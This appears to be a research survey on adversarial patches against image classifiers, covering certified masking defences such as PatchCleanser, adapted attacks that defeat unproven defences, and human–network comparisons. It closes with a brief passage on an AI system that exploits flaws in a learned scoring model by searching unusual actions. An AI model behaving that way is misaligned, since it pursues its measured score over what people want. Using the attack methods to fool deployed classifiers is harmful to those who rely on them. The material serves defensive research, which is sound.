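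Carter and colleagues compared networks with people on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten possible labels. With only 5% of the pixels left, four people labelled 19.2% of the pictures correctly, while the CNNs scored over 92%. But the chosen pixels were specific to each network. One ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94.8% of its own reduced pictures, whereas a separately trained copy correctly labelled only 25.8% of them. This suggests that the search for pixels partly exploits the quirks of one network, as a computed patch can.

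Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the pixels are valid statistical signals. They trained new copies of Inception v3 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 10% of their pixels. These networks correctly labelled 71.4% of similarly reduced validation pictures, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full pictures. If bamboo makes "giant panda" more likely, using it helps a network predict labels, which is all the network is trained to do. On this view, the main problem is in the photographs, and the network has learned from them correctly.

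The retraining result may overstate how much information the pixels themselves carry. A network that had already labelled each picture selected which pixels to keep, so their arrangement may reveal that label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can leak the class. For example, if the first network kept pixels on the left for one label and on the right for another, the second could learn this pattern without recognising any object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still includes a separate test designed to reduce such leakage. One could measure how much leakage contributed here by painting all the kept pixels white and training a network on the resulting masks.

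Even if the signals are real, pasting 9% of one photograph into another would not necessarily change the second photograph's label. A local edit has to outweigh everything else in the picture, while the kept pixels only have to outweigh a blank background.

### Small pieces and whole objects in newer networks

More accurate networks may need even fewer pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), Kelly, Chanchal and Blake tested 15 networks, searching for small sets of pixels that preserve a network's top label, whatever its confidence. On average, these sets covered 5% to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA, 13% to 14% for versions of ResNet-152, and 23% to 25% for Inception networks.

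Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets may be a sign of overfitting in large networks. The small sets could also mean that these networks are better at classifying mostly blank pictures, which would fit ConvNeXt's good results when tiles were missing.

The percentages depend on the search method. Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the picture in this study but only 9.14% in the one by Carter and colleagues, even though Carter's team also required 90% confidence. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest set. The results also differ for mislabelled pictures, which needed larger sets than correctly labelled ones in the tests by Kelly and colleagues but smaller ones in Carter's tests on CIFAR-10.

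A network that can label a picture from a few pixels may still be able to use the whole object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests this with pairs of generated pictures. The two pictures in each pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The network chooses from nine categories and scores a point only if it labels both pictures correctly, so random guessing would succeed for about 1.2% of pairs.

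| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained on captions | 77.8% |

The scores are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, so the BagNets differ from one another by only a few pairs. The BagNets' low scores still make it unlikely that the other networks succeeded just by recognising features along the seams between pieces.

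ViT-B and SigLIP have almost the same ImageNet accuracy and the same basic design, but very different anagram scores. This suggests that training strongly affects how a network combines distant parts. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) similarly emphasises large-scale data and a tendency to join separate pieces of contour, rather than architecture. Training to increase shape bias, by contrast, hardly improved anagram scores.

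The anagram study also restricted attention inside DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when each tile could attend only to tiles one or two steps away, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers. It hardly changed when each tile could attend only to tiles further away. The network evidently needs long-range attention to recognise how the pieces fit together.

But long-range attention may also let a single patch affect how a network processes the whole image. Among the 86 networks in the study, those with higher anagram scores tended to be more robust to noise. The study didn't test computed patches, so a network could be good at recognising whole objects and still be easy to fool with one small patch.

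## Guaranteeing the label by masking the image twice

Removing a patch's influence is a more direct test of whether it caused a label to change than examining attention or gradient maps. If the correct label returns once the patch can no longer affect the scores, the patch caused the mistake, and the rest of the image contained enough evidence for the correct label. Some defences remove the patch's influence automatically, without knowing where the patch is. For many photographs, they can also prove that no patch up to a stated size will change the label.

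### Leaving out extreme evidence

PatchGuard, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, uses networks such as BagNet, which average local scores across the image, so a patch needs extreme local scores to change the label. PatchGuard looks for a region with suspiciously high evidence for a label and leaves that region out.

This limits how much an attacker can change the result. Suppose the 17-pixel BagNet gives gazelle a lead of 2 over lion at every position, and a simplified defence masks any region where lion leads by more than 10. A 32-pixel patch touches 5.3% of the positions, and the defence masks them if the patch pushes lion's lead above 10. A patch that keeps lion's lead just below 10 shifts the scores by almost 12 at those positions, which lowers gazelle's average lead only from 2 to about 1.4. PatchGuard sometimes masks harmless regions too, but leaving out a few local scores rarely changes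 the label of an ordinary picture.

Researchers measure such defences by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier provably labels correctly under every edit of a stated kind. The usual edit is one square patch with any content, anywhere in the picture. PatchGuard with BagNet has a certified accuracy of 26.0% for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph. Its accuracy on unedited photographs is 54.6%, because BagNet's small receptive fields limit what it can recognise.

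### Two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid this loss by masking the picture itself, so their method works with any classifier. It needs a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions in each direction, they space the masks $s$ pixels apart and make each one $m$ pixels wide:

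$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1 .$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, this gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, with starting points at most 33 pixels apart. In each direction, a patch therefore starts at most 32 pixels after some mask does. Since the patch is 32 pixels wide, it ends within that mask.

The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask to the picture separately and record the 36 labels. If they all agree, return that label.
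2. If they disagree, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all 36 of these two-mask pictures get the same label, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

A simple majority vote wouldn't work. For most locations, only one of the 36 masks covers the patch completely, so a patch computed to raise "lion" could produce that label in 35 votes out of 36. The second round selects the outvoted label if it stays the same under every further mask.

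Masking twice also helps with ordinary pictures. In the photograph of the Pomeranian and the ball, a mask over the dog's face might give "tennis ball" while the other masks give "Pomeranian". A second mask over the ball would probably change the label again, so the defence would reject "tennis ball" and return "Pomeranian".

### Why no single patch can change the answer

Suppose the network labels a clean photograph of a gazelle correctly under every pair of masks. This includes using the same mask twice, so the label is also correct under every single mask. An attacker now adds a patch of the stated size. At least one mask covers it completely, and under that mask the attacked picture is identical to the clean one. We can check each way the defence might return a wrong label:

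- **All the first-round labels agree on a wrong label.** This can't happen, because the mask that covers the patch gives "gazelle".
- **A wrong label passes the second round.** This can't happen either. One of the second masks covers the patch, which leaves the clean photograph under two masks, and the network labels that "gazelle". The 36 labels therefore can't all be wrong.
- **The defence falls back on a wrong majority.** In that case, "gazelle" was outvoted in the first round, so the defence tested the mask that covers the patch. With the patch hidden, every second mask gives "gazelle", and the defence would already have returned it.

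The proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains or how the network works. It therefore covers a grey square, a piece of lion fur or a tiny traffic light as well as a computed patch, as long as the edit fits inside the stated square. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence.

Certifying a test photograph requires checking the classifier's label under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. If any label is wrong, the photograph is not certified. It may still be safe, because the proof shows only that passing the check is sufficient for safety.

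### Results on ImageNet

This table gives results from Xiang and colleagues for a patch covering 2% of the image. Clipped BagNet is an older defence that caps BagNet's local scores instead of masking them:

| Network and defence | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 ms |
| BagNet with PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
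| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser | 81.6% | 53.0% | 570 ms |
| ViT-B with PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| ViT-B without a defence | 84.8% | none | 17 ms |

PatchCleanser lowers ViT-B's ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point but makes it about 40 times slower. With four masks instead of 36, it takes 79 ms per image and still certifies 44.3% of images. Each of the four masks is 128 pixels wide by the formula above, and two together can hide up to 63% of the image.

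The team also attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with computed patches. The undefended ViT labelled none of them correctly under the stronger of two attacks, yet PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of the same photographs. In the certified photographs, the network could recognise the object even with two masks in place. The patches therefore changed the label because they had too much influence on the undefended network's output, not just because they hid something essential.

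### When two masks already change the label

PatchCleanser can only guarantee labels that survive plain occlusion. To protect against a patch covering 2% of the image, the network must tolerate two masks that together hide up to 16%. ViT-B lost less than one point of accuracy when a random tenth of the image was missing, but certification is much stricter because the label must survive even the most damaging pair of masks.

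Training on partly covered pictures with Cutout raised the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 from 41.6% to 53.0% and that of ViT-B from 59.4% to 62.1%. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained on harder examples in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*. Their method finds the single mask that most increases the network's error, then the second mask that most increases it when combined with the first. This takes 71 tests per picture instead of hundreds. For a patch covering 3% of the image, the method raised the certified accuracy of ViT-B from 58.1% to 62.3%. However, no training can make a photograph meaningfully certifiable if two masks hide the whole object.

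Small objects generally have lower certified accuracy for this reason, but size isn't the only factor. PatchCleanser certified every test photograph of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of those showing the Appenzeller, a Swiss mountain dog. ImageNet includes several similar-looking breeds, so hiding a few markings may be enough to change the predicted breed.

The same problem could cause a gazelle to be given a label that isn't even an antelope. Suppose that covering a gazelle's horns changes its label to "impala", and an attacker adds a patch that makes most of the first-round labels "lion". The mask that covers the patch gives "gazelle", but adding a second mask over the horns gives "impala". Because these labels disagree, the defence rejects "gazelle" and may fall back on "lion", even though the network doesn't label any masked version of the clean photograph "lion". Treating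 all antelope labels as one would fix this failure, but the defence could then guarantee only the label "antelope".

Traffic signs are an extreme case. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that with normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. They then trained a ResNet-50 on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, concentrated on the centre, which raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%.

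Attacks can often fail even when certified accuracy is low. When Saxena and Verma computed a separate patch for each sign, the normally trained ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser labelled 74.6% of the signs correctly, and the retrained one 85.7%. The gap between the normally trained model's certified accuracy of 4.8% and the 74.6% it achieved under attack is probably partly because the certificate is strict and partly because the attacks weren't as strong as possible.

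### Newer defences and their cost

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces computation by splitting the network in two. The early layers have small receptive fields and process the picture once, so a patch spoils only some of their output. The defence then applies its masks to that output and reruns only the later layers. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended ViT, and their certified accuracy is more than 18 points higher than that of earlier fast defences. Rerunning more of the network improves accuracy but takes longer.

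*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a version of PatchCURE had 81.4% ordinary accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch. Three defences based on smoothing, which classifies many partial views of a picture and combines the answers, had ordinary accuracies of 69% to 71% and certified accuracies of 38% to 41%.

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test photographs with known labels, but Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to certify labels for pictures in actual use, which are unlabelled and may already contain a patch. A check that all the masked versions get the same label as the unmasked picture fails if a patch has changed that label, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original one. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE may still return the right label for such a picture, but they can't certify it.

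MRCert uses combinations of up to four masks, and can certify the right label even when a patch has fooled the base network. In a test on 500 photographs attacked with 32-pixel patches, MRCert returned and certified the right label for 24.8% of those that fooled the base network, while PatchCURE certified none. The extra masks make the conditions for certification harder to meet, so MRCert's certified accuracy on clean photographs is only 39.5%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. The paper reports 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

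Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim much better results in *CertMask*, with 84.5% ordinary accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for a 2% patch, using a single round of masks. Their masks cover every possible patch six times. If the masked pictures get different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there isn't one.

The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule recovers the right label. Suppose the classifier returns "gazelle" for six masks that cover the patch completely and for a seventh that covers most of it. The right label then has seven votes instead of six, so the defence may return the most common label, which could be "lion". Without a proof that rules this out, the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

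Lyu and colleagues' method may not always save computing time over PatchCleanser. They emphasise that its computing time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But by their own formula, covering every 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs only 36 when the first-round labels agree.

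### What the guarantee leaves out

The defender has to choose in advance the largest patch size the defense will cover. If the real patch is larger, it may not fit inside any mask, and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer and barely affects PatchCleanser's ordinary accuracy, but certified accuracy gradually falls because the masks must be larger.

ViT-B's certified accuracy drops to 46.1% with a patch 64 pixels wide (8% of the image) and to 20.5% with one 112 pixels wide (a quarter of the image). The everyday pictures that SNAFUE pasted into photographs covered about 15% of the image, so a guarantee for 2% patches wouldn't apply to them.

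PatchCleanser also certifies fewer images when the patch can be any rectangle or when there are two patches. In tests on 500 photographs, it certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, including long, thin strips. It certified 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. Covering two patches takes two masks, so the network has to label the picture correctly under every combination of four masks.

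The guarantee doesn't apply to faint noise spread over the whole image, because every mask leaves most of the noise in place. The proof also fails if an attacker combines a patch with such noise, since covering the patch no longer gives a masked version of the clean photograph.

### Defences without a proof

Other defences try to find and weaken patches without proving that this will work. Digital watermarking uses a gradient map to find dense clusters of influential pixels, then masks them. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) instead suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in computed patches.

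Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested both on ImageNet with patches in the corners of the picture. They first used an attack that ignored the defence, then one that took it into account. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Width of patch | Smoothing, ordinary attack | Smoothing, adapted attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adapted attack |
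|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Adapting the attack was fairly simple. Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step when they computed the gradient, so the search favoured patches that still worked after smoothing. The masking step in digital watermarking has no useful gradient, so when calculating how to adjust the patch, they treated that step as if it left the picture unchanged. This approximation was good enough to defeat the defence.

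These results show how misleading it can be to test a defence against an attack that wasn't adapted to it, though they don't show that every unproven defence fails. Even PatchCleanser's accuracy in the test on 1,000 photographs fell from 77.2% to 69.9% when the attacker used twice as many steps and tried ten locations instead of one. A stronger attack might lower it further, but no single patch of the stated size can reduce it below the certified 63.6%.

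## The same edited pictures shown to people

A changed label is a mistake only if people can still recognise the object, so it matters how much of the object they need to see. In direct comparisons, people recognised mostly hidden objects far more often than the CNNs of the late 2010s did. But human recognition can also fail abruptly. Part of the measured gap also comes from differences in viewing time and in the answers people could give.

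### Recognising an object from fragments

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Most of the pictures revealed only randomly placed fragments of the object. Each appeared for 25 to 150 milliseconds, and people then chose one of the five categories. With about 35% of the object visible, they were right 80% of the time. With 10% visible, they were right 59% of the time, while guessing would give 20%.

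The team tested AlexNet and several other ImageNet networks on the same pictures. They used only whole objects to train a simple classifier on each network's features, which chose among the five categories. AlexNet did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible, and the other networks, including ResNet-50, led to the same conclusion.

This comparison favours people, who have seen half-hidden animals and chairs all their lives. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the human experiment with unfamiliar shapes, and people could still categorise them from fragments. However, these people still had a lifetime of practice with objects that block one another.

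People also did better when a black surface visibly covered the missing parts than when the fragments appeared alone. A visible cover seems to help people account for what is missing. For ResNet-50, black tiles instead added evidence for labels such as "crossword puzzle".

### Interrupting the brain

In some trials, a noise pattern followed the picture immediately. This lowered accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest viewing times, but it severely lowered accuracy for fragments at viewing times of up to 100 milliseconds. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) similarly found that such a pattern impaired recognition only when something covered part of the object.

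The usual explanation is that visual signals first travel forward through the brain, from the eye to areas that respond to whole objects. Signals then pass back to earlier areas or circulate within the same area, which researchers call recurrent processing. The noise pattern interrupts this later stage. A standard CNN has only the forward stage, so on this account it lacks the stage that people need most when an object is hidden.

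Recordings from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy fit this account. Signals that distinguished between categories appeared about 50 milliseconds later for fragments than for whole objects. The noise pattern also tended to impair recognition more for pictures that caused longer delays, but the correlation was only 0.37 and came from two electrodes. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) notes that recurrent processing also contributes when objects are in plain view.

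Tang and colleagues then added recurrent connections to one of AlexNet's last layers. They set the connections so that the activity produced by each whole object was stable and the activity produced by a fragment would drift towards one of these stable patterns. This raised accuracy on fragments to 57%. When they fed in the noise pattern after only two steps, accuracy fell to 37%, much as it does for people.

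Newer work suggests that a network with enough layers can recognise partly hidden objects without recurrence. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) trained 23 kinds of network on small pictures in which one item of clothing covered 50% to 75% of another. A network with twelve convolutional layers and no recurrence nearly matched the best recurrent network. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of processing steps, whether they came from extra layers or from reusing the same ones. The delays in the brain may therefore show that people need more steps to recognise partly hidden objects, without showing that a network needs recurrence to do so.

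Recurrent networks were distinctive in recognising the hidden item better if they first identified the item in front, a process called explaining away. Once a network has identified a bag, it can attribute the bag's edges to the bag instead of counting them as evidence about the shirt behind it.

Kang and colleagues looked for the same effect in people. Volunteers saw a single object, then a picture of one object partly covering another, and had to identify the covered one. They were right 76.5% of the time when they had just seen the covering object, and 72.5% when they had seen an unrelated one. This fits explaining away, but the preview also let people rule out the covering object as the answer. The result comes from 41 volunteers, because the other 141 failed the online experiment's quality checks.

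### Vehicles behind real objects

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, used more natural covers and gave people unlimited time. Their 500 pictures showed aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, with two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over each vehicle. These objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the pictures. A red box marked the target, and 25 people typed what was inside it, without knowing that there were only five possible answers.

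The networks had learned from ImageNet, and the team trained them further on 4,049 photographs of unobstructed vehicles:

| Who classified the pictures | Nothing hidden | Mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| AlexNet with recurrent connections | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Network that combines parts | 92.9% | 67.0% |

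The recurrent connections were like those Tang's team had added to AlexNet. They raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks hid the object, but gave no improvement over ordinary CNNs when real objects hid it. As with grey squares and branches, success with artificial covers didn't carry over to natural ones.

The human score of 93.3% is probably too high for a direct comparison. It excludes 5,359 of the 24,700 usable answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one. If all of these counted as wrong, people would score 73%, which is still higher than every network in the table, but their lead over VGG16 would shrink from 31 percentage points to about 10. This estimate is pessimistic because an answer such as "vehicle" isn't really wrong, and a network that must choose one of five labels can't give such an answer.

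The size of the gap is specific to networks of that period. When Kassaw and colleagues tested people and networks on real occluders in 2024, Swin scored only a few points below people.

### Where human recognition collapses

People can also fail to recognise a picture after a small change. Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest piece of a photograph that people can still recognise. They started with the whole object and showed people smaller or blurrier versions, continuing as long as at least half of the viewers recognised one. They stopped when most people recognised a piece but failed to recognise any slightly smaller or blurrier version of it. These pieces, called minimal images, can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels.

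The recognition gap measures how steep this drop is:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{share who recognise the minimal image}) - (\text{share who recognise the reduced version}) .$$

According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision systems that Ullman's team tested on the same pieces. The team concluded that people use features that the systems lacked.

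But the search chose these pieces because human recognition dropped sharply there, so the large human gap was partly a result of the selection. A network could have equally steep drops in other places. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such drops by testing every square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They compared crops that differed by a one-pixel shift or by two pixels in width, and counted a crop as fragile if such a change moved the correct label into or out of the network's top five.

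For ResNet, nearly 2% of crops were fragile even when their sides were 80% as long as the photograph's shorter side. When the sides were 20% as long, nearly 8% were fragile. For about 0.4% of these smaller crops, every way of trimming two pixels changed the result. About half of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Srivastava and colleagues report that people recognise both crops in such a pair about equally often. Human recognition drops sharply only when very little of the object is visible, whereas the networks could fail with most of the picture in view. Nobody could test people on every crop, because that would take thousands of judgements per photograph and anyone who had recognised one crop would remember the object in the next. The tests could therefore have missed rare sharp drops on larger crops.

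The one-pixel shift behind these results isn't strictly a local edit. It removes a thin strip at one edge of the crop and adds one at the opposite edge, but it also moves everything else relative to the network's filters. To separate the two effects, the team moved a small picture around on a black background, which kept its content complete. In a small network, pooling over larger areas almost stopped this movement from changing the label, but it barely reduced the number of fragile crops. The edge strips therefore seem to matter, even though people hardly notice them.

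### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, compared people with networks in another way. They told volunteers that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Most of the experiments had about 200 participants and no time limit.

Several experiments used 48 abstract patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to receive labels such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Another used 22 photographs with LaVAN patches, the small squares of computed noise that Karmon and colleagues placed in a corner. The last column gives the share of pictures for which people chose the machine's label more often than guessing would predict:

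| Pictures | Options | People above chance | Pictures above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second label | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Photographs with LaVAN patches | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with computed surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

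These percentages can look like rates of agreement, but they are not. In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time. If they knew the answer for a share $k$ of the patterns and guessed the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.74 ,$$

so $k$ is 0.48. On this simple model, people could work out the machine's label for about half of the patterns. The share of people above chance needs a baseline too. Someone who clicked at random on the 22 LaVAN photographs would get more than half right about 42% of the time, so 42% is the figure to compare with 87%.

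Offering only two labels also makes the task easier. A yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, even if nobody would call it a bagel unprompted. When the alternative was the machine's second choice ("pretzel" for this blob), people picked the machine's first choice on fewer patterns. They still did better than chance with all 48 labels on the screen. For 63% of the patterns, the machine's label was among the five that people chose most often, compared with about 10% for guessing. The results hardly changed when the question was "What is this?"

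Zhou and Firestone concede that people probably couldn't name the labels without seeing the options, but reply that a CNN also has to choose from a fixed list. For the LaVAN photographs, however, the network's list included the correct label and people's options didn't. Someone shown a subway train with a patch in the corner had to choose between "milk can" and another wrong label. The experiment therefore can't show whether the patch would ever lead people to choose a wrong label when the correct one was available.

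The experiment shows that people can see something of the target in the patch, as Karmon and colleagues had suspected. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier that must return a single label cannot express this difference.

### Faint changes that affect people

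If people and networks use some of the same visual features, a change computed to mislead networks might also mislead people. The best tests of this idea made faint changes to the whole picture instead of adding a patch.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes to pictures using ten CNNs at once, after blurring the input roughly as the human eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 of the usual 256 levels, which is noticeable but leaves a cat recognizable. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten noise patterns, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

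Changes computed to make classifiers label cats as dogs and dogs as cats made people less accurate. The same changes turned upside down reduced accuracy less, so the loss wasn't just due to noise. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but only borderline for snakes and spiders.

In another condition, neither option was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the category targeted by the change more often than chance, which a general loss of picture quality can't explain.

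With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that recurrent processing may make people more robust, or that people may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that nobody can find by attacking CNNs. An attacker can't calculate how each pixel affects a brain's response, as they can for a network's output.

A later experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo (2023), described in the 2024 LessWrong forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, makes the second explanation more plausible. It used adversarially trained networks. Changes computed to alter these networks' labels also altered people's answers, even when people saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

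The size of a change $\delta$ here is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} ,$$

with colour values from 0 to 1. Gaziv's team allowed sizes of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 30 shifts each value by about 20 of 256 levels. Turning a black square 17 pixels wide white would use up nearly the same budget. But the search could spread its changes over the whole picture, so the result doesn't tell us whether a patch of that size could change what people see.

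It is also unclear whether these people made a mistake. If a picture of one animal has been changed enough that viewers see another, the second animal may be the right answer. Human judgement is the only standard for pictures that aren't real photographs, so a person is wrong only if they would answer differently after a longer look.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their failures overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If two observers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the pictures and their failures are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

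$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) .$$

Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share on which this actually happens. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 68 pictures. If both are wrong on 12 pictures, each is also wrong alone on 8, so their results match on 84 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. If both are wrong on only 4, their results match on 68, as expected by chance, and $\kappa$ is 0.

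$\kappa$ is hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Treated as a single observer, the people in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for VGG16. Even if VGG16 failed on every picture that people got wrong, $\kappa$ would be only 0.21, because VGG16 fails on so many others. A low value could therefore mean either that people and networks tend to fail on different pictures, or just that the network fails on more pictures. Comparing observers at similar accuracy, for example by hiding more of the object from people, would help to separate the two.

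Error consistency also doesn't measure which wrong label each observer gives. If a person calls a half-covered gazelle an impala and a network calls it a crossword puzzle, the two count as agreeing. Zhu and colleagues compared which vehicles people and networks mistook for which others. That comparison distinguishes between wrong labels but doesn't show whether people and networks made mistakes on the same pictures, so studies of small patches need both measures.

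### Why people and networks disagree

One explanation is that networks use real patterns that people ignore. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* summarises the main evidence, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019). For example, a researcher could add faint noise to photographs of birds so that a network labels them "bicycle", store them under that label, and do the reverse with bicycles. Every label would look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on such pictures does well on unaltered photographs. It must have learned from the noise, so the noise must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled object.

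Not every mistake comes from a useful pattern. The same post describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres had the same centre, but one was slightly larger. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its decision boundary had slightly the wrong shape, so a search could still find points that it got wrong. Only the distance from the centre mattered in this task, so there was no hidden pattern for people to overlook.

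The idea that people ignore patterns that classifiers use also doesn't explain the effect of visible patches well, because volunteers could see something of the target class in the LaVAN patches. They would presumably still call the main object a train if they had that option. If so, people and classifiers differ in how much weight they give the patch.

That fits a second explanation, that networks make too little use of how an object's parts are arranged. Zhu and colleagues built a network that detects parts, such as wheels and number plates, and checks whether their positions make sense for each vehicle. It was the most accurate network in their test, scoring 67.0% with most of the vehicle hidden, 4.4 points above VGG16 but far below people. Its training pictures came with labels for 113 kinds of part, which may account for some of its lead over VGG16.

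CNNs can learn some of this structure when the task requires it. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2023) tested them on sketches, which have little texture, and found that they learned how small features fit together, though the features they needed spanned at most about 4% to 5% of the picture. Networks trained on much more data, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, can recognise larger arrangements, as the anagram test showed, so this explanation applies best to older CNNs.

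A third explanation is that the experiments exaggerate the difference. Viewing times ranged from 25 milliseconds to unlimited, and answer formats ranged from a choice of two options to a blank text box. People perform more like networks when viewing time is short, and a vague answer typed into a blank box can be counted as missing. Training matters too, because Tang's and Zhu's teams both trained their classifiers for the task only on unobstructed objects, while people had seen partly hidden objects all their lives.

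Unequal conditions could explain much of a 10-point gap. They are a less convincing explanation for Srivastava's fragile crops, which people recognised at similar rates before and after a tiny trim. A proper test would give people and networks the same patched photographs and the same list of labels, always including the original object, and would test people at several viewing times. If people chose the patch's target only during brief viewing, the extra time would explain why they otherwise resist the patch. If they never chose it, even at 25 milliseconds, the difference between people and networks would have to arise in the first forward sweep of visual processing.

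### A small version of the alignment problem

Some researchers see this mismatch as a small version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. In both cases, people can't write down a judgement as rules, so they train a system on examples of it. The system agrees with them almost every time, but they can still find inputs on which it fails badly if they deliberately search for them.

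*Ironing Out the Squiggles* applies this to an AI system that chooses actions using a learned model's scores. The model could be right about nearly every ordinary action and still be unsafe, because the system would search through a huge number of unusual ones. Computed patches show the same effect on a small scale, since they usually change a classifier's label where ordinary pasted photographs do not.

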